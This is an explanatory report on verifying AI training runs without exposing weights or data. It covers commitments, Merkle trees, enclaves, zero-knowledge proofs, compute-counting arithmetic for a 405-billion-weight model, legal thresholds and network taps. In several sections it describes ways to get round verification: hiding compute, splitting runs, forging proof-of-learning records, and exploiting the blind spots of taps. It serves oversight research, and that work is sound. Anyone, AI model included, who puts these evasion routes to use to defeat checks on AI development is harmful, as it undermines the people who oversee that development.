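# Verifying AI training runs without revealing model weights or data

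## The inspection problem and the tools for it

Verifying a training run means checking, from outside, an AI developer's claims about how much computation the run used, which data went into it, or which model it produced. The evidence for these claims is largely trade secrets, so researchers look for ways to prove one narrow fact about a run while keeping the rest hidden.

A developer that has trained a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 language model, might tell an inspector that the run took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. (Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly 10^15 operations a second each, would take about 116 days to reach that number, running without interruption.) The inspector may be a regulator, an auditor or a rival government. If it takes the developer's word, it has no way to catch a lie. It could instead demand the model, data, code and logs and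 redo the calculations, but the developer would then have to hand over its product to prove how large the run was.

### What the developer keeps secret

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. The example model has 405 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about 810 gigabytes. Training starts from random weights. In each training step, the chips take a batch of text from the training data, compute the model's predictions, measure how wrong they are, and shift every weight slightly to reduce the error. A large run repeats this step many thousands of times, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months. The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, which contains the current weights and whatever else the software needs to resume training from that point.

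Training is almost repeatable. Anyone with a checkpoint, the settings and the next batches of data can redo the next training steps and get the same weights, apart from small differences that the hardware introduces. Several methods for checking a run depend on this.

The weights are worth the most, because whoever copies them has the model without paying for the training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes work at this scale as a billion-dollar undertaking. A copy also leaves no trace, so nobody can reverse a leak. The training data may include licensed text or users' private records. The methods (the model's design, the settings, and the mix and order of the data) would save a competitor much trial and error. States also worry that a rival inspecting their industrial or military systems may find weaknesses to exploit (Harack, *AI Verification*,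 2026).

The inspector can have secrets too. Harack's example is a test of whether a model knows about biological weapons. The test itself contains dangerous knowledge, and a developer that sees the questions beforehand can train the model to pass it.

Even handing over the weights would not settle the claim in the example, because nobody can reliably tell from 405 billion numbers how many operations produced them. The inspector needs evidence about the history of the run, and that history also contains the data and the methods.

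### The tools, tried on a sealed list

A much smaller problem shows what each tool does. A firm wants to convince an inspector that its list contains at most ten names, without revealing any of them.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, commonly 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. If the firm hands over the hash of its list on Monday, it cannot strike out a name on Friday and pass off the result as Monday's list. But the inspector could work out what is on the list by hashing likely lists until one matched.

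A commitment closes that gap by adding a long random number to the list before the firm hashes it. The firm later "opens" the commitment by revealing the list and the number. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) identifies the two properties that matter: the commitment is hiding (it reveals nothing about the contents) and binding (the firm cannot open it to different contents).

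With a Merkle root, the firm can open one entry at a time. It puts the names into sixteen slots, commits to each slot separately, hashes the sixteen commitments in pairs, hashes the eight results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, remains. To open a slot, it reveals the contents, the random number and four other hashes, from which the inspector can recompute the root. For a billion slots, thirty hashes are enough. The firm can therefore open six slots to show that they are blank and leave the other ten closed.

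This proof is incomplete because the firm may have written two names into one of the closed slots. A commitment stops the firm from changing the list, but someone or something still has to examine the closed slots.

An enclave lets a machine do the inspection. It is a part of a chip designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. The firm loads the list into the enclave with a short program that checks the list against the root, counts the names and outputs only "yes" or "no".

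Attestation is a chip's statement about which program it has loaded, signed with the chip's own secret key. The inspector compares the hash in the statement with the hash of the agreed program, which rules out a substitute program that always outputs "yes". The inspector must still trust the chip. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the protection in recent chips probably would not withstand every attack that a state could mount.

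A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip. The firm uses the list and its random numbers to compute a proof that the committed list has at most ten names, and the inspector checks the proof with a public procedure. Balan and colleagues give the three requirements: an honest firm can prove a true statement, no firm can prove a false one, and the inspector learns nothing except that the statement is true. Making the proof takes far more computation than counting the names.

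Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is useful when a list is divided among several parties. Suppose three branches of the firm each hold some of the names. Each branch splits its count into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the other branches. Each branch then publishes the sum of the numbers it holds. These three sums add up to the total, but no branch has seen another's count. A longer protocol of the same kind can reveal whether the total exceeds ten without revealing the total.

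Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The firm encrypts a 1 for every name and a 0 for every blank, and the inspector adds up the encrypted values without being able to read them. This gives an encrypted total. Only the firm has the key, so the inspector also needs proof that the firm encrypted the right values and decrypted the total honestly.

All of this takes little computation for a list of ten names, but in a training run the list corresponds to terabytes of checkpoints and data, and the count may involve repeating parts of a computation that ran on thousands of chips for months.

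### Shavit's proposal of 2023

Work on checking large training runs goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a plan from Harvard for enforcing rules on training within and between countries. Under the plan, firmware on every AI chip saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory at random times and logs a hash of that copy. The developer keeps a training record containing the data in order, the settings, the random seed and a series of checkpoints. Governments track chips from the factory onward so that inspectors know who owns each one.

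The inspector then picks chips at random, checks them for tampering, reads the logged hashes, and demands a training record that leads to the weights behind each hash. At first the developer hands over only hashes of the record. The record itself goes into what Shavit calls a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. There the two sides re-run segments of the training and test whether the run followed the rule.

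One chip from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, which keeps the number of inspections manageable. Shavit assumed ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. A run of 10^25 operations that finished in 30 days would occupy about 1,300 of them, or 0.013%. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip from that run has a 95% chance of holding at least one after a month. The probability that s randomly chosen chips all miss the run is then

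(1 − 0.95 × 0.00013)^s

and it falls to 10% at about 19,000 chips a month, or roughly 232,000 a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that makes 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, had 280 in 2021. The workload grows with the world's stock of chips and shrinks as the run gets larger, so the method suits the largest runs and would struggle with small ones.

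Shavit presented the plan as a set of open problems. The hardest was catching a developer that submits a fabricated training record leading to the right weights. Nobody had a provably reliable way to do this, and researchers had already broken an earlier scheme for checking such records. The firmware also could not easily distinguish training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to stay exempt.

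Later proposals kept much of the design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) keeps the partial re-running of declared work in a data centre that all parties trust. Baker and colleagues split the task into checking that declared computation was what the developer says it was and checking that no undeclared computation took place. The tools above mostly help with the first check. A developer could pass a perfect inspection of one run while hiding a second run elsewhere. Finding the hidden run takes chip registers, visits to data centres, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

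### Who needs an answer now

Regulators already rely heavily on developers for claims about training runs. In the European Union, a developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of crossing a legal compute threshold and must document an estimate accurate to within 30%, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, adds in *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* that the developer chooses how to make the estimate. The UN Scientific Advisory Board counts the EU, the US and China among the places with self-reporting requirements of some kind, but says that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Still, a regulator can order a company in its own territory to keep records and punish it for false ones, so weaker tools can be enough for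 it.

A government has no such power over a rival. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the US would pause frontier development if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP describes their letter and recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The Associated Press article *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November.

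*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, examines what the two countries could check. It draws on past cooperation, considers how a governance goal can become a concrete claim that someone can check, and discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The paper adds that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that workable arrangements need more research, testing and contact with the authorities and companies concerned. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in China writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about weights or data.

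*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through an example of such an agreement. The US and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and neither could carry out such a run undeclared and unmonitored. Each side would get warning of what the other was building, but the agreement would not cap anything. Daley worries that adding assurance may expose something of strategic value, and that limiting exposure leaves doubt, which domestic opponents can use to demand more inspection. In early 1963, Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. That year's treaty left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checks.

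Zero-knowledge proofs and the other tools are meant to weaken that link between assurance and exposure. They cannot make states want an agreement. Daley concedes that a state that expects a lasting advantage from being first has little reason to join, and Panda and McKeon (2026) note in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political.

Estimates of how ready the technology is differ widely. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) find that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, though some would take major investment in infrastructure. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the approaches they review need years of research first. The two findings are compatible, because Scher and Thiergart also say that physical access to data centres can often substitute for missing technology.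 The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for verification hardware that would satisfy rival states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Pilots have begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo, which has a stake in how ready the technology is judged to be, describes its own trial system for re-running work on a rack of Nvidia chips.

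### The order of an inspection

Harack sketches the core of an inspection between states. The developer's hardware produces commitments during the computation, and a secure data centre under joint oversight later checks the real data against them and releases a result. A full inspection of the 405-billion-weight model has more steps. The two sides first restate "the run was small enough" as a claim with a number and a rule for what counts towards it. The developer commits to its training record during the run, because if it waited until afterwards, it could tailor the record first. The two sides also agree on a checking program and what it may output, ideally only a pass or fail.

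The developer and inspector then need a way to run the program on the secret material. They can use chips that attest to the software they are running, or re-run samples of the training in a facility that both sides guard. If there is no machine they both trust, they can use zero-knowledge proofs, secure multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption. A pass applies only to the model the program examined, so the inspector still has to establish that the developer is using that model. Claims about the training data may need separate statistical tests. The inspector also learns more than the verdict during the process. Both sides have to consider this leakage and the cost when choosing a method, and agree in advance on what happens if the check fails.

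## Stating a claim about a training run, and counting its computation

Most rules about training are too loose to check as written. "Developers must report very large training runs" leaves open what counts as an operation, whether later adjustments to the model belong to the run, and which model the report is about. For the 405-billion-weight example, a version that an inspector could find true or false might read: "Fewer than 10^26 operations went into the weights with this hash, counting pre-training, all later training and the generation of synthetic training data, with an operation in any number format counting as one." (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and improves particular skills.)

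Drafters differ on which computation to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts any process that optimises a model's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU's guidelines also count generating synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for use in training, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. If a developer uses 10^25 operations to have an old model write textbooks for training a new one, the EU guidelines add those operations to the new model's total, but the draft treaty's wording does not clearly cover them.

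A precise claim can still be the wrong one to check. Baker and colleagues point out that an inspector can confirm that a run used fewer than X operations without learning whether X has much to do with the danger.

### Size, identity and data

A size claim is about how many operations were used to train a model. The inspector needs the number of operations in every computation that affected the weights. Developers usually gain by understating the total, because duties and bans apply above a threshold.

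An identity claim ties a set of weights to a particular run, or to the model that customers are using. The inspector has to know that the recorded training ends in those weights and that the developer has not swapped them since. Otherwise, a developer could show the genuine record of a small run and sell a different model. Size claims therefore depend on identity claims. A later section covers how to check an identity claim.

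Data claims concern what the model learned from. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, give the example of a limit on the share of the data that a public classifier flags. To check a data claim, the inspector needs a complete list of the training data and a test for the property in question. Depending on the claim, a developer could cheat by leaving documents off the list, for example to claim that the data contain no patient records, or by adding documents it never used, for example to claim that the data contain enough licensed text.

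### The example model's operations

Size claims have the most developed arithmetic. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the example model, gives the two numbers that the usual formula needs: 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. To make a prediction, the model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP (floating-point operations). Working out how to change the weights takes about twice as much again. That gives 6 FLOP per weight per token:

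6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. It is 38% of the 10^26 limit in the claim.

The formula omits most of the computation in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the same text. This computation grows with the length of the text. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* includes it and gives a total of 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a text of 8,192 tokens, or about 6.5 FLOP per weight per token. Over 15.6 trillion tokens, that comes to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 9% more than the formula gives.

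Late in pre-training, Meta lengthened the texts to 131,072 tokens in six stages, using about 800 billion tokens in total. At the full length, NVIDIA's formula gives roughly 14 FLOP per weight per token. Meta's paper can be read as counting these tokens separately from the 15.6 trillion, in which case they add at most 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That would not put the run over a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but a similar difference could determine whether a run within 10% of its threshold exceeded it.

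### A cross-check from chip-hours

The inspector can also start from the hardware and multiply chip-hours by speed. Meta's model card, as reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. On the 16,384 chips that Meta used at most, this is about 78 days. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second in BF16, the 16-bit number format in which Meta measured its speed. No real run reaches the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another. Meta reports 380 to 430 trillion per chip, a utilisation of 38% to 43%. At 400 trillion:

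(30.84 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (4 × 10^14 FLOP per second) ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 17% more than the formula gives. Downtime probably explains much of the gap. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, 419 of them unplanned, and reports an effective training time of just over 90%. Subtracting 10% leaves 4.0 × 10^25, which lies between the formula's result and the count that includes attention. The remaining difference is too small to explain with these figures, because the speeds are rounded and the chip-hours may include some post-training.

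So the two methods agree well when the developer is honest about its speed. If it isn't, the same 30.84 million chip-hours could contain far more training:

| Assumed speed per chip | Total FLOP in 30.84 million H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Meta's reported speed (400 trillion a second) | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| NVIDIA's 16-bit benchmark (54% of peak) | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| NVIDIA's 8-bit benchmark (43% of a doubled peak) | 9.4 × 10^25 |
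| 16-bit peak | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit peak | 2.2 × 10^26 |

Chip-hours alone therefore do not show that this run stayed below 10^26, so the inspector also needs evidence of the number format and the efficiency. At the speed of NVIDIA's 16-bit benchmark, training on Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 21 million chip-hours. A developer that reached this speed but claimed Meta's speed could use more than 9 million chip-hours for undeclared work. That figure is probably too high, because the benchmark lasts 50 training steps on at most 2,304 chips, and a run of several months on 16,384 chips loses time in ways that a short test does not. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given job and cluster as an open research problem.

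### Where the formula fails

The simple formula assumes that every token passes through every weight. In a sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, each token uses only some blocks of weights. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion weights, uses 13 billion of them per token, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Counting only the active weights gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while counting all of them would give 4.1 × 10^25. Trinity Large's file is about as big as the example model's, but its training took about 3.5% of the computation. An inspector who knows only the file size can be wrong about the computation by a factor of 30. The inspector also needs the number of active weights, a design detail that a developer may want to keep secret.

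Chips also do work that the formula ignores. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) measured 8.32 FLOP per weight per token in its training runs. This is higher than the formula's figure mainly because the software discarded intermediate results to save memory and later recomputed them. At that rate the example would come to 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP, although Meta avoided this recomputation at the 8,192-token length. Crashes also add work, because the chips must repeat whatever they did after the last checkpoint. It seems reasonable to leave repeated work out of a size claim, because it does not improve the model. But an inspector who measures the hardware then has to subtract it, and the developer can exaggerate how much there was.

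Lower precision is easier to deal with. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers lets a chip do more operations per hour but leaves the formula's count unchanged. If a rule converted everything into 16-bit equivalents, an 8-bit operation might count as half, so switching could lower the count. Scher and colleagues avoid this by taking the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw total.

A single model also commonly comes from several runs. Meta averaged checkpoints from the last phase of pre-training to produce the final pre-trained model, and during post-training it averaged models from experiments with different data or settings. Under a threshold of 10^25 operations, a developer could train four branches with 9 × 10^24 operations each, declare each as a small run, and average the results into a model that used 3.6 × 10^25 in total. A size claim should therefore apply to the final weights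 and include every run that contributed to them.

Computation is hardest to count for reinforcement learning after pre-training. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per weight for every token that the model generates or reads while sampling answers, and 6 for every token it trains on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also counts a pass over the generated tokens by a reference model. If the reference model is the same size, a token that is generated, passed through the reference model and trained on takes about 10 FLOP per weight.

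Discarded answers make the figure much higher. In post-training, Meta had the model write between 10 and 30 answers to a prompt and kept the best. Meta used this to make training examples, which is simpler than reinforcement learning, but the arithmetic is similar. With 30 answers of equal length, writing them takes 60 FLOP per weight for each token position, and training on the best one takes 6. An inspector who applied the formula only to the training tokens would miss about 90% of the computation.

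### Why an upper limit is harder to verify

A developer could prove that it spent at least 10^25 operations by opening enough of its training record to show that much real work, and nothing it left out could make the claim false. But a claim of "fewer than 10^26" can be false because of computation missing from the record. The example run accounts for 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the inspector still has to rule out that at least another 6.2 × 10^25 went into the same weights.

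*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes several ways to hide part of a run's computation. A developer with its own data centre could declare that 80% of its computing serves customers and 20% trains models, when all of it belongs to one large run. Reinforcement learning makes this lie easier because the model generates text during training as well as when serving customers. The developer could also present successive stages of one run as unrelated runs, or disguise the results of earlier computation as ordinary outside data.

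One response is to account for the whole data centre. The computation available for hidden training is the total capacity minus whatever the inspector can confirm went to other work. A developer hiding training would understate the computation used by the run, but it would have to overstate the computation used by its customers. The inspector therefore needs lower limits on all the other work to get an upper limit on the run.

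Meta's cluster had about 24,000 chips, of which the 405B run used up to 16,000. Over 78 days at the same speed, the other 8,000 or so could have performed about 2.2 × 10^25 operations. Even if all of that work had secretly gone into the model, the total would be about 6.0 × 10^25, still below the limit of 10^26. Getting from the run's reported total to 10^26 would take about 43 million more H100-hours at Meta's speed, or about 20 million at NVIDIA's 8-bit benchmark speed. A claim of "fewer than 10^26" is therefore much easier to defend than "fewer than 4 × 10^25", which a few per cent of hidden work would make false.

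*Technical Options* also proposes counting operations in hardware. A guard device on each chip's data connection would keep a table with an operation count for every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds. It would send the table along with any data, and the receiving device would keep the higher of the two counts for each chip. Separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, A would add B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With the table, A has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the table would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that chips already exchange.

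Outside data needs its own rule, because a developer could use it to bring in the product of an earlier run without counting that run's computation. Under the proposal, either an auditor vouches for the data or the system delays its use. If each run had to stop at 10^26 operations and its data could re-enter only after three months, a developer would need around 30 months to reach a total of 10^27.

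The design can miss work whose results no chip passes on, such as failed attempts at writing synthetic reasoning, and discarded attempts can make up most of the computation in reinforcement learning. It also covers only chips that carry the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists secret manufacture and stockpiles of ordinary chips as ways around it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead propose keeping a running total of computation inside a cryptographic proof (see the later section on zero-knowledge proofs). Their design does not yet cover sparse models or reinforcement learning.

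### Thresholds and reporting duties in late 2026

The European Union has the most detailed rules on counting. Its guidelines treat training computation above 10^23 FLOP as one sign that a model is "general-purpose". Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission first proposed 10^22 and raised the figure after a public consultation. It also quotes the Commission calling computation an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings further duties. The developer may contest this with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The example model's training computation is almost four times the 10^25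 threshold.

The EU accepts the developer's own documented estimate as evidence. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) includes a hardware-based method, and WilmerHale describes the alternative as architecture-based. These correspond to the chip-hour calculation and the formula above. In the example, their results differ by 17%, within the permitted error of 30%. The permitted error matters more near the threshold, because a developer that reports 9.9 × 10^24 could have used almost 1.3 × 10^25. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, discusses the difficulty of estimating computation for complex architectures and calls for standard methods.

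The Commission's full enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. The "Digital Omnibus", an amending regulation, delayed other parts of the Act but not the duties for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the regulation as applicable from 27 July. The 10^25 threshold may not last. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

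In the United States, a 2023 executive order set a federal threshold of 10^26 operations, but the next administration revoked the order in January 2025. Two state laws use the same threshold. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but neither specifies how to count operations. The example model's pre-training computation is well below the threshold.

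The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under the accord to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. It is not yet clear whether those auditors will check how much computation a run used.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require far more evidence than any of these. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the example used 38 times as much) and require approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP. It would cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP, which is about 41 billion tokens for the example model by the simple formula. Before a monitored run could start, the developer would have to give inspectors an estimate of the total FLOP and supervised access to all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors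 at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

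## Committing to a record of the run while it happens

An inspector cannot practically repeat the 3.8 × 10^25 operations of the example run, so it examines a small part and draws conclusions about the rest. This works only if the developer fixes the whole record before learning which part the inspector will examine. A developer that knew the inspector would look at steps 4,000 to 4,100 could compute those steps honestly and invent the others.

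Recent schemes therefore have the developer commit to the record first. A random draw then picks some positions, and the developer opens the record at those positions.

### What the developer commits to

Before the first training step, the developer fixes everything that determines the run. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, it publishes a single hash:

H(hash of the specification ‖ Merkle root of the data ‖ Merkle root of the initial weights)

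H is a hash function, and ‖ means joining the items end to end. The specification is a machine-readable description of one training step: the model's layers, the number formats, the seed that shuffles the data, and the order in which chips add up their results. The inspector gets only its hash, so the model's design stays secret. *OVIG* (2026), a blockchain-based scheme for checking a training provider's work, fixes much the same items, including the schedule for how strongly each step changes the weights. But it makes the data and the initial model public, so a developer who must keep them secret could not use it.

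If the developer left the training data out of the commitment, it could later search for data that fit a false record. If it left out the initial weights, it could start from a model it had already trained and omit the earlier computation from its total. The random seeds matter because they determine every random choice in the run, such as the order of the data.

During training, the developer adds a link to a hash chain after every step:

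link(t) = H(link(t − 1) ‖ commitment to the weights after step t ‖ hash of the network traffic in step t ‖ t)

Each link depends on the one before it, so changing step 500 would change link 500 and every later link, which the developer has already published. The traffic hash comes from an outside device (see below). The developer also commits to some intermediate values (six tables of numbers per layer in this design) so that the inspector can check one part of a step without the rest.

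*ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking fine-tuning that a customer has outsourced, also puts the links into a Merkle tree, so that the developer can open a single step without opening the others. The developer saves a checkpoint of the full training state at regular intervals. To check a step, the auditor re-runs training from the last checkpoint before that step and compares the state after each step.

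Neither the developer nor the inspector should control the random draw of positions to check. *SciCheck* (2026) takes its random numbers from something that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. *ReplayAudit* combines the last link with the output of a public beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers, although the tested version drew the numbers locally after the record was final. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the inspector choose a seed before training and publish a commitment to it. When training ends, the inspector signs the last link and reveals the seed, which determines the positions. The commitment hides the seed from the developer until then and prevents the inspector from changing it after seeing the record.

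### Proof-of-learning and the false records that passed

Much of this caution comes from the failure of an earlier scheme. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way for a model's owner to prove that it had trained the model, for example after a theft. The owner saves the weights every k steps, along with the settings, a list of the data items used in each step, and hashes of those items. It encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and has it timestamped. The verifier loads one checkpoint, re-runs k steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

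The verifier accepts any result within a fixed distance of the recorded weights to allow for hardware noise. To save computation, it re-runs only the training that produced the few largest weight changes in each pass through the data. Honest training mostly changes the weights in small steps, so Jia and colleagues expected a forger to need large jumps.

They did not prove the scheme secure. They argued that running training backwards from the final weights takes at least as much work as training, and found in experiments that several other ways of cheating gave no advantage. Later in 2021, another group published an attack as a counterexample. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that the working version of that attack succeeded only if the forger could choose the checkpoint interval. They also found that, on the two image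 classifiers from the original experiments, forgers could produce false records that passed verification using a small fraction of the computation needed for training. One kind passed even when the verifier checked every update.

Fang and colleagues blame a fixed tolerance that was too loose for many steps and a selection rule that let forgers predict which updates the verifier would check. A tolerance that scales with the size of each update stopped all the attacks known at the time. But they could not show that it would stop new ones, because nobody has a precise model of how hardware noise affects training. They conclude that a formal proof of robustness is not currently possible for this kind of scheme.

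Their other experiments were more encouraging. They tried to find a genuine sequence of training steps that led to someone else's weights and took less computation than the original training, and every attempt failed. The successful forgeries contained false steps that passed the check.

This matters for size claims because a developer hiding a large run, like a thief, needs a training history that takes little compute and ends in a given set of weights. The developer also has the intermediate checkpoints and random seeds, which the thief in these papers lacks, so results on how hard forgery is for a thief may not apply to a developer.

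Later schemes changed both weak points. *SciCheck* draws segments at random and measures the error relative to how far the weights moved in that segment. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow no tolerance and require bit-exact determinism, which has its own cost (see the section on re-running). Fang and colleagues also recommend committing to the data, because a forger would then have to produce all of it in advance and not just the part under examination. (The section on data claims covers a related scheme, proof-of-training-data.)

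### Tying the record to physical work

The developer supplies everything in the record so far, so it could compute a consistent record for a small model on a few machines while the declared cluster did something else. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a study of record-keeping in reinforcement learning, also points out that an intact hash chain and an exact replay show that nobody altered the record afterwards, but not that the claimed training procedure produced it.

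So something outside the developer's control has to observe the work. Chips in a large run must combine their results in every step before they can continue, which produces constant traffic between servers. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the inspector installs taps on the network connections that carry this traffic. A tap hashes the traffic into a Merkle tree, and the root goes into the link for that step in the developer's chain. If the inspector later picks a value that crossed the network, the developer has to open it both in its own commitment and in the tap's, and the two values must agree. The tap also counts exchanges, which would outnumber the links in the chain if the developer trained for longer than it declared.

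A network card can do the same job if it attests to its software. Many clusters could use such cards without new equipment, but the inspector then has to trust the card's maker and firmware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see the cards as a stopgap until inspectors have their own taps.

A tap handles the developer's most valuable data, so the developer needs protection from it as well. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes that the inspector receive only hashes while the developer keeps the original traffic. The developer recomputes every hash from its own copy to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. The tap's messages omit timestamps because their last digits could carry hidden data. If the inspector later asks for the traffic behind a hash and the developer cannot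 produce it, the developer fails the check.

Taps have large blind spots:

- Chips inside one server talk over their own fast connections (NVLink, in Nvidia's machines), which a tap between servers cannot see. Large runs often split each layer across the eight chips of a server, so the tap misses the traffic from that part of the work.
- A job that fits inside one server may produce no traffic between servers at all.
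- A tap sees nothing on a cable that the inspector does not know about. Cankaya therefore treats guards, cameras and inspections of the wiring as a precondition.

Matching the traffic to the record is also unsolved. The communication software splits the data and adds up partial results along the way, in a layout that changes with its settings, so the values sent over the network often appear nowhere in the record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this mapping the central open engineering problem of their network design. Speed is another difficulty, because they want a tap built on open hardware that hashes at least 400 gigabits a second, and Nvidia's BlueField-3 network card hashes about 80 gigabits a second in software.

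Cankaya prefers to tap the links that connect a group of chips to the outside, which carry much less traffic. For chips that serve customers, the group can be as small as a few hundred, but a training run has no such natural boundary. Its taps would have to go either on the links that leave the whole cluster or on the fast internal network, where they would probably record only random samples. Taps are ordinary equipment (the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to capture its trading traffic), but nobody has yet shown that splitting the light in a cluster's fastest fibres works under realistic conditions.

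Other tools, such as the chip firmware in Shavit's plan, could record what happens inside a server. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor next to each AI chip that saves snapshots of the chip's memory. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. The inspector would have to trust a device for every chip, which is far more devices than taps would require.

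### How many samples are enough

Suppose a fraction f of the items in a record is false and the inspector examines k of them at random. Each one is sound with probability 1 − f. The chance of catching at least one false item is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

| False fraction f | Chance with k = 300 | Chance with k = 4,605 | Samples needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | all but 10^−20 | about 300 |
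| 0.1% | 26% | 99% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 37% | about 30,000 |
| One in a million | 0.03% | 0.46% | about 3 million |

The formula does not include the size of the record, so if 1% of the items are false, 300 samples work as well for ten billion items as for ten thousand. But if only one item in a million is false, 4,605 samples will miss them all more than 99% of the time. In a record of a million items with one false item, a 95% chance of finding it requires examining 950,000 items.

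The figure of 4,605 comes from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who use it for sampling single numbers within one table. Checking a whole training step takes more work than checking one of those numbers. If 1% of steps are false, a check of 1,000 sampled steps has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing every false one. A single false step in a run of 100,000 would escape the same check 99% of the time.

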